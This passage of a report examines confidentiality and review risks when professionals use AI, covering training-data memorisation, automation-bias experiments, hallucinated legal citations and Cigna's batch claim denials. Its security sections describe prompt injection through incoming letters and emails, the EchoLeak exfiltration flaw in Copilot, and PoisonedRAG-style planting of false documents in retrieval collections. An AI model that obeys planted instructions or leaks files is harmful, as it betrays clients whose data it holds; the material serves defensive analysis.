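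The other way is to train a model on the firm's case files. Training changes the weights, which all users share, so the firm can no longer give one lawyer access to a file and deny it to another. Some models do memorise their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document. The code.europa.eu text is therefore too cautious about some models when it calls memorisation a matter of scientific controversy.

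The GPT-2 result shows that memorisation happens, but not how often a particular firm's model would do it. GPT-2 is also an old model, and developers now take steps to reduce the problem. It is also legally unsettled whether a model's weights can contain personal data. Most firms are safer keeping confidential text in a searchable collection than training a model on it. They can control who searches a file and delete it when the client leaves, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

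### Hostile text that arrives as ordinary work

Professionals have to read what outsiders send, wherever the model runs. A law firm receives letters from opposing parties, and a hospital receives referrals from clinics it doesn't control.

A language model may obey an instruction planted in a document it was only meant to read, such as a letter containing the words "send me your client's file." The model receives its own instructions and the letter as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design reliably separates the two. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, and filters catch many of them, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the weakness may never be fully removed.

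Partial resistance protects less well against an attacker, who can keep trying, than against accidents. If an assistant ignores 99% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A real attacker would also learn from the failures.

#### A flaw in a closed tool

The best-known case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of the tool that the Upper Tribunal recommended. It can use an employee's emails and an organisation's files to answer questions. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security, in *Breaking down "EchoLeak"*, described a flaw through which an outsider's email could make Copilot send out information it had access to, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

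EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a weakness rather than of an actual theft. But a business contract and a promise not to train on customers' data did not protect against it. Copilot had legitimate access to the files inside the boundary, and the email exploited that access. The tribunal was right that such a tool doesn't publish what users upload, but it went too far in saying that lawyers can use one for summaries without risk to confidentiality.

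#### False entries in a collection

Hostile text can also do harm by being false, without giving any instruction. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) chose questions and a wrong answer to each, then added false texts to collections of millions of documents. Five texts per question were enough to make systems give the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The defences the researchers tried did not stop the attack.

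A large collection therefore offers little protection, because the system answers only from the few passages it retrieves. The models in the study are now old, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could add documents to the collection. That assumption fits a public encyclopedia or a shared inbox better than a library of approved hospital guidelines. Controlling who can add or edit documents, and recording each change, protects the hospital. Running the model on a private server doesn't provide that control. A firewall wouldn't stop a false dose from reaching a doctor either, because the answer can stay within the hospital's own network.

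#### Why tools and web access weaken the boundary

A model that can only show text to its user can mislead her, but it can't act on anyone else. Developers now often connect models to tools that can search files, send emails or change records. Hostile text that deceives such a model can cause an unwanted action as well as a bad answer, and the action will run with the permissions of the employee who started the task.

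Web access exposes the model to planted pages, and it can also leak confidential information without any attacker. If the solicitor's assistant searches for past settlements and includes the employer's name and the client's diagnosis in the query, the search company receives both, even though the firm hosts the model on its own server.

The risk of theft is greatest when an assistant can read untrusted text, open private files and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities makes theft much harder. Hokkaido's hospital removed web search. A law firm could let one assistant summarise incoming mail without access to client files, and let another work on those files without access to the inbox or the internet. This division is less convenient, because neither assistant can compare a new letter with the whole file and draft a reply. An organisation that wants one assistant to do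 all of this can at least require a person to approve every outgoing message.

### What an organisation can check for itself

The best-supported protections are those an organisation can test without the provider's help, because it can then examine the system itself rather than a description of it. For example, it can monitor the server's network traffic for outgoing data, log in as a junior employee and ask for the partners' salaries, or confirm that an assistant has no tool for sending email. Such tests can miss faults, and staff have to repeat them when the software changes.

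With an outside service, the customer mostly has to trust what the vendor says about whether it trains on customer data, how long it keeps the data and which staff can see it. Independent audits can make these statements more credible, and a contract gives the customer a remedy if they are false, but neither lets the customer see what happened to a particular document. A vendor's claim that its model resists hostile instructions deserves even less trust, because nobody can test every message an attacker might write.

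Some users don't record which arrangement they chose. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies that used language models to analyse material such as interviews. Fifty of the studies discussed data privacy, but 34 did not say whether they ran at least some of their models through a website, through a programming interface or on local machines. Only five reported using a local model. Readers of the other studies cannot judge whether the participants' words stayed private.

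A firm can also protect confidential details without relying on the vendor by removing them before the model receives the document. The solicitor could replace her client's name and leave out the diagnosis if the summary doesn't need it. Names are easy to spot, but other details may identify someone in combination, such as a job title and a date of dismissal. Birss reports that judges have found AI helpful in spotting such combinations when they anonymise judgments. A firm that uses AI for this check has to run it on a system it already trusts with the full text.

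## Whether professionals catch the errors they review

Professionals miss many of the errors that researchers plant in a machine's output for them to review. In the experiment closest to ordinary review of a language model's drafts, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Review works better when the reviewer is better at the task than the machine, or has some indication of which outputs to doubt.

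### Why a wrong answer can look right

Automation bias can lead a pharmacist to approve a wrong dose because the software usually gets doses right, or to overlook a missing warning because nothing in the draft prompted her to think of one. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

Automation bias often combines with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Once the pharmacist has tentatively accepted a draft, she may search the record for an entry that supports it and stop when she finds one that roughly matches.

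Language models may make both tendencies worse. Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but a model's false sentences are as well written as its true ones. Errors are also harder to catch when the cited case exists. A lawyer who searches a database for an invented case will probably discover within a minute that it isn't there. When the case is real, she finds the right names, the right court and perhaps the right subject, and has to read the judgment to learn that it doesn't support the point. Westlaw's citation of *Robers* was an error of this kind.

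The claim that fluent, confident text increases automation bias so far rests only on an argument about how people read. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the claim plausible, but its survey of the research found no direct test.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave two groups long answers written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims on the web. One group also had the model's guidance on checking them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in wrong ones. The participants had no expertise in the subjects, so a lawyer reading a judgment might do better. But requiring reviewers to look things up won't help much if they look mainly for evidence that the answers are right.

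### Errors that doctors missed

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested review in the strict sense, in which a doctor reads a draft and decides whether to send it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, and on average the doctors missed 66.6% of these faulty drafts.

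Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Most missed even the misspelling, a surface flaw that should put a reader on guard, so polished writing can't fully explain the missed errors.

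Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Others edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that counts edited drafts as proof of review would therefore overestimate how well its doctors review them. Among the doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have missed the same blood clot when writing a reply themselves. They also knew that no real patient would read what they sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. Doctors may be stricter at work than in a simulation, but the pilots didn't measure what share of errors they caught.

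Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

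Graders who didn't know each doctor's group scored the reasoning. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have read the planted errors.

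The training didn't fully protect these doctors from flawed AI advice. It may have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because both groups had taken it. The comparison group had good AI advice rather than none, so we can't tell whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effect, though for an older kind of system. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced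 were much less affected, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions.

### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

Green thought that having people commit to a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's was promising. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). In their experiment, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The AI, which was not a language model, was presented as a classifier that assigns one of two labels. The researchers edited its labels by hand to control how often it was wrong.

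The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate. In fact, it correctly labelled nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's label before they classified a recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the label and could change their answer.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, participants who had judged first scored 52%, barely better than chance, while those who had seen the AI's label first scored 65%. The researchers had expected the group that judged first to do better.

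The initial answers of participants who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they had not become worse at listening. Only their final answers deteriorated. Since every label in the last block was wrong, anyone who changed an answer to match the AI gave up a correct one. Their confidence in their own answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Only six of the 48 participants reported the AI's decline without being asked specifically, and only 18 said the system had become less reliable when the researchers asked about changes in it.

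Review helped somewhat once the system deteriorated, because the participants were then right more often than the AI, but they would have done better without any AI. Review did harm while the system was working well, since the participants' accuracy on the first ten recordings was 81%, below the AI's 90%. By the formula for the error rate after review, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct labels, depending on how many of its wrong labels they caught.

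A real system would rarely fall to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it isn't clear which change produced the result. Still, the experiment is evidence that making an initial judgement doesn't reliably prevent automation bias.

A trial with a language model also found no overall advantage in doctors judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points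 higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient most.

Everett and colleagues noticed a possible reason. When the doctor went first, the model received her answer before producing its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis 48% of the time when she went first and 3% of the time when the model did. The model may have been repeating the doctor's ideas. A hospital that wants a real second opinion should therefore keep the doctor's answer out of the model's input until the model has finished its analysis.

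Even if an initial judgement doesn't improve the final answer, it lets a hospital measure how accurate its doctors are on their own and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. It's less clear how a professional would judge first when reviewing a drafted letter or leaflet, since writing the whole text first would defeat the purpose of having a draft. A pharmacist could note the dose and the essential warnings before she opens the leaflet, but neither of these trials tested that.

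### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

If an AI is more accurate than the person who reviews it, adding the person may lower the quality of the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to find out how often this happens. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread:

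*g* ≈ (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). They did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone (*g* = −0.23).

When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two experiments by the same research team, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and the other on identifying birds, which used the same set-up and equally accurate AI.

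A similar pattern appears in diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors took part, and the median score was only two points higher for those with access to the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone did far better than either group. The table compares this trial with the bird and hotel experiments and with the trial by Everett and colleagues, who reused the same cases and scoring scheme.

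| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with an ordinary language model (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 instructed to compare answers (means) | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024 used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall pattern when they repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with an almost entirely new set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscores about 70% of people without it. The combination again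 did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35).

The update covers 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone, and those come from experiments that may be unusual. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked their work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the main result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, conventional review.

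These averages don't settle whether an organisation should require review. Where the law forbids a machine from deciding alone, the relevant comparison is with a person working alone, and people usually do better with AI. Researchers also pick the better of person and machine after seeing the scores, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance and may not know which is better on its own patients. The averages also put slightly awkward answers and dangerous ones on the same scale. They are still evidence against assuming that an accurate system becomes safer whenever someone checks it. As models improve, more reviewers will be less accurate than the system they check, as the people judging hotel reviews were.

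Reviewers who are too sceptical of an AI also reduce accuracy. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested a specialised AI, again not a language model, that marks heart scans showing a dangerously narrowed valve. The AI correctly flagged every severe case among 200 scans. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases without it and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease that is less obvious on scans, and these errors persisted even though the AI had flagged the cases correctly. Warning reviewers to distrust the AI could make this problem worse.

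### When review helped

The bird experiment suggests that review helps when the reviewer knows things that the machine doesn't. Recchia and colleagues found that this could also explain some of an optimistic result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone, and credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data on factual questions, they found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

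This supports the case for professional review where the professional has private knowledge of the client or patient. A solicitor who knows that her client wants to keep a customer can reject a demanding letter even if the model has written it well. But on questions of general knowledge, reviewers will have less to add as models learn more.

Reviewers also did better when they were shown which advice might be wrong. In a 2026 trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating colour-coded red, amber or green. The researchers computed this rating from the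 judgements of three other language models from different developers. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval is wide, and because the doctors got both kinds of information together, nobody can tell which one helped. The researchers also planted the errors themselves. Three other models may easily spot a planted error, but they could share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, because all four were trained on similar text. The doctor would then see a reassuring light beside a wrong answer.

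Seeing the arguments for each possible answer may also help people catch errors. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. This safeguard is most attractive where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

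The model in the trial by Everett and colleagues showed doctors where their reasoning agreed with its own and where it differed, and gave a critique of each diagnosis. Both groups improved significantly over conventional resources, unlike the doctors in the 2024 trial that used the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute this to how they set up the model. That is plausible, since the model alone scored about as well in both trials, but the trials had different doctors and graders. Among doctors who gave their own answer first, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The trial tested collaboration on a diagnosis and included no planted errors, so it doesn't provide a catch rate either.

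A model that helps doctors avoid one common error can lead them into others. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested whether the model DeepSeek-R1 could help doctors classify deposits in the neck arteries from written reports. With the model, junior doctors made their most frequent mistake in 21 readings, down from 88. But 33 of their 800 readings, about 4%, were right without the model and wrong with it, mostly where the report was ambiguous or the case fell between categories. Reviewers who have learned to trust the model on common cases need to be warned about borderline ones.

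Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 update that results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both produced a complete answer. They had suggested this in 2024, based on only three experiments. The division of labour may not have caused the improvement, since the experiments also differed in other ways. The finding is consistent with the proposal that people supply the facts and the model supplies the wording.

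Evidence from real clinics is thinner and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a language model prepared information for consultations. A computer could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the model's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if doctors barely used the assessments, and the comparison does not measure how many errors a doctor would have caught.

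### Why the two safeguards can fail together

The case for combining closed data with professional review assumes that reviewers catch at least the same share of errors when closed data leaves fewer of them to find. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 5% are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of those 50 errors, 20 get through.

The organisation now restricts the model to a closed collection, which halves the number of errors to 25. If reviewers still catch 60%, ten errors reach clients, half as many as before. But if the remaining errors are subtler and the catch rate falls to 30%, an average of 17.5 reach clients, only 2.5 fewer than before the restriction.

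The catch rate can fall this far without any change in the reviewers. Suppose 25 of the 50 original errors were obvious, such as invented cases, and reviewers caught 90% of them. The other 25 were subtle, such as real cases that don't support the point, and reviewers caught 30%. They caught 22.5 obvious errors and 7.5 subtle ones, or 60% of the total. If the collection prevents exactly the obvious errors, most of the errors it prevents are ones the reviewers would have caught anyway.

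In terms of probability, an error reaches the client if the collection fails to prevent it and the reviewer then misses it:

P(both fail) = P(collection fails) × P(reviewer misses | collection fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The organisation may use the reviewers' overall miss rate of 40% in the last term only if the two failures are independent, so that reviewers miss the remaining errors exactly as often as they missed errors before. The result would then be half of 40%, which is 20%, or ten of the original 50 errors. But in the example reviewers miss 70% of the remaining errors, so the result is 35%, or 17.5 errors.

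The collection only removes errors, so it can't make matters worse if reviewers work as carefully as before. But if they become less careful and catch fewer than 20% of the remaining 25 errors, more than 20 get through, and the organisation would have been better off with the worse model. Dell'Acqua (2022) observed something similar among recruiters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than those whose AI the researchers had deliberately made imperfect. Time pressure and loss of skill could reduce the catch rate further.

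A closed collection may also help reviewers catch more errors by giving them a source to check the output against, though it would not help them catch mistakes in the source itself. None of the experiments described here varied both the collection and the review, so the direction of their combined effect is unknown.

An organisation can't take a catch rate from one system, or from a published experiment, and multiply it by another system's error rate. It has to measure how many errors reviewers catch in drafts from the system it uses. The test drafts should contain the kinds of errors that this system still makes, such as citing real sources that don't support the claim, or the test will overstate how well its reviewers catch errors.

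## Whether review holds up under ordinary workloads

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer worked for six hours on an AI-drafted brief and still filed it with three false quotations. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case, and the judge increased his sentencing level for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, which produced a first draft. Howe then added to the draft in the same file. He prepared a second brief, replying to the prosecution, the same way.

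The file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious. The brief attributed three quotations to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two of the court's own decisions, but none of these sources contained the quoted words. It also misstated both decisions. It described *Washington* as reversing an increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld one. In *Anthony*, the court did set an increase aside, but on a narrow point about counting that had nothing to do with Farris.

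Howe admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft. He told the court that he didn't know the program well and that he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career. The judges answered that a lawyer must verify citations whatever tool he uses, even one from a trusted legal publisher, and that Howe should not have left staff to supervise the tool's work. They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent their opinion to the officials who discipline lawyers. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to start the briefs again.

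Howe's six hours were ample time to look up three quotations, but he says he spent them adding to the draft, so a timesheet would have been poor evidence that he had reviewed it. Other reviewers do lack the time, or gradually lose the skill. Review can hold up under an ordinary workload, but only if the organisation uses some of the time AI saves to check the AI's work.

### What the court cases can and can't show

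There are many cases like Howe's. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Many people in the database are not professionals. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the 2,184 entries on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The rest involved people such as judges and expert witnesses. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

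In most of the lawyers' cases, nobody recorded which tool produced the error. Of the 117 cases with a named tool, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

These counts can't be turned into error rates because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. That number is probably growing quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases could therefore rise even if lawyers were checking as carefully as before.

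The count of errors is also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted about 720 federal cases in the database and only about 340 from state courts. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which could inflate the count.

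Nor can the database supply a catch rate, because an error that a lawyer corrects before filing never reaches a judge.

The trend is also uncertain. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating". Charlotin's quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, though he has also developed an automated citation checker, which gives him an interest in technical solutions. Some of the fall may reflect delays in logging cases. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, but he had logged only 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.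 The counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

Workload is a plausible cause of many of these failures. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, about half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn describes people with heavy caseloads and too little support, to whom AI must seem like a godsend. But small practices dominate the American profession, so one would expect them to dominate the list too. Showing that they fail more often would require comparing them with larger firms that use AI as much for similar work.

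### The price of a proper check

AI saves time on a task only if

*d* + *c* + *pr* < *t*

where *d* is the time needed to get a draft, *c* the time to check it, *p* the chance that the check finds something to correct, *r* the time to correct the draft and check it again, and *t* the time the job takes without AI.

People forget *r* most easily. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft by the chatbot Claude. The review had worked, but the lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

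Better models have cut drafting time (*d*) to minutes, but checking time (*c*) doesn't necessarily fall with it. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that newer free versions of ChatGPT cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which can take longer to verify. One of them, GPT-5.1, got 6.57% of its citations wrong. If errors fell at random, a brief with 20 citations from that model would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.9343²⁰), and the lawyer would have to check all 20 to be sure of finding any errors.

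Whoever receives the document also has to spend time checking it. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state says that people without lawyers, who used to file one or two motions, can now file ten in 20 minutes. The judge had to read one document, probably written by a chatbot, to find out that it cited the law accurately but none of that law was relevant.

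A professional who reviews drafts all day faces the same pressure from volume. In a hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers work eight-hour days and need 15 minutes to decide a claim unaided. An AI system can draft the decision almost instantly, and checking the draft properly takes six minutes.

| | 50 decisions a day | 500 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for each, with one reviewer | 9.6 minutes | 58 seconds |
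| Total time for proper checks | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| Total time without AI | 12.5 hours | 125 hours |

At 50 decisions a day, one reviewer can check them all and have three hours left. At 500, the office needs seven reviewers instead of the 16 caseworkers it would need without AI, so it can cut its staff by more than half and still check every decision properly.

If the manager keeps only one reviewer, that reviewer can spend six minutes on each of 80 drafts and sign the other 420 unread. Even if she catches 60% of the errors in the drafts she reads, she catches less than 10% of all the errors. Nothing about the AI forces this result, and a qualified person still signs every decision.

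A manager might keep only one reviewer because the office doesn't pay for most of its mistakes. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit, for example, bears the cost herself unless she appeals.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

American doctors were signing off on machine decisions at this speed before language models were in use. The health insurer Cigna had a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for particular illnesses. The system sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial.

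ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal records that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total; ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of cases handled.

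Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care.

Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. If the records and the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors signed denials without doing that review. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. According to former executives, the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. At that price, real review would have cost more than the denials saved, which may explain why Cigna skipped it.

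Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

After the report, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about a fifth of denials of advance approval for treatment, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this rate can't be assumed to hold for all denials.

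Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge later rejected some of their claims but left them a narrow way to continue, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Three years after the suit began, the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked for more time and mentioned a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California trial was then scheduled for November 2027.

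California's Senate Bill 1120 has since clarified the duty to review such denials, but regulators checking whether doctors fulfil it still have to ask how long each decision took and which records the doctor opened.

### When reviewers lose practice

Extra time may not be enough if the reviewer is getting worse at the job. In 1983, Bainbridge described a more gradual form of the problem Green saw in public agencies. As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose skill and awareness of the situation. But they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need both most.

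The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

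Loss of skill could explain that fall, but so could a change in patients or workload, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Spotting a growth on a moving video, which the AI helped doctors do, also takes a different skill from finding a false sentence in a letter. The study is a good reason to measure skill in other professions, but it doesn't reliably predict how much skill a lawyer will lose.

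Short experiments can't settle whether reviewers keep their skill. The participants who judged first in the heart-sound test kept theirs, but they heard only 40 recordings. Someone who reviews drafts for three years has far longer to get out of practice.

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. A trainee solicitor learns what a judgment decides partly by reading many of them and writing summaries that are poor at first. If a model writes the summaries from her first week onward, she may later have to review its work without having learned to do it herself. Mitchell and colleagues take the position that people need solid knowledge of a field before they can step in when a system fails, though much of the evidence they cite about language models is early.

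An employer can preserve skill by having staff do some cases unaided. If the benefits office set aside one case in 20, reviewers would spend 15 minutes instead of 6 on each of those cases, and the average time per case would rise from 6 to 6.45 minutes. That seems a modest increase, but nobody has established that one case in 20 is enough to preserve skill.

### Many steps behind one result

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing each one as it goes. Suppose the benefits office replaces its drafting tool with an agent that opens a claimant's records, looks up the rules, calculates the payment, updates the file and sends the letter. If each decision takes 40 steps, 50 decisions a day produce 2,000 steps. The reviewer who had 9.6 minutes to check each draft now has about 14 seconds to check each step.

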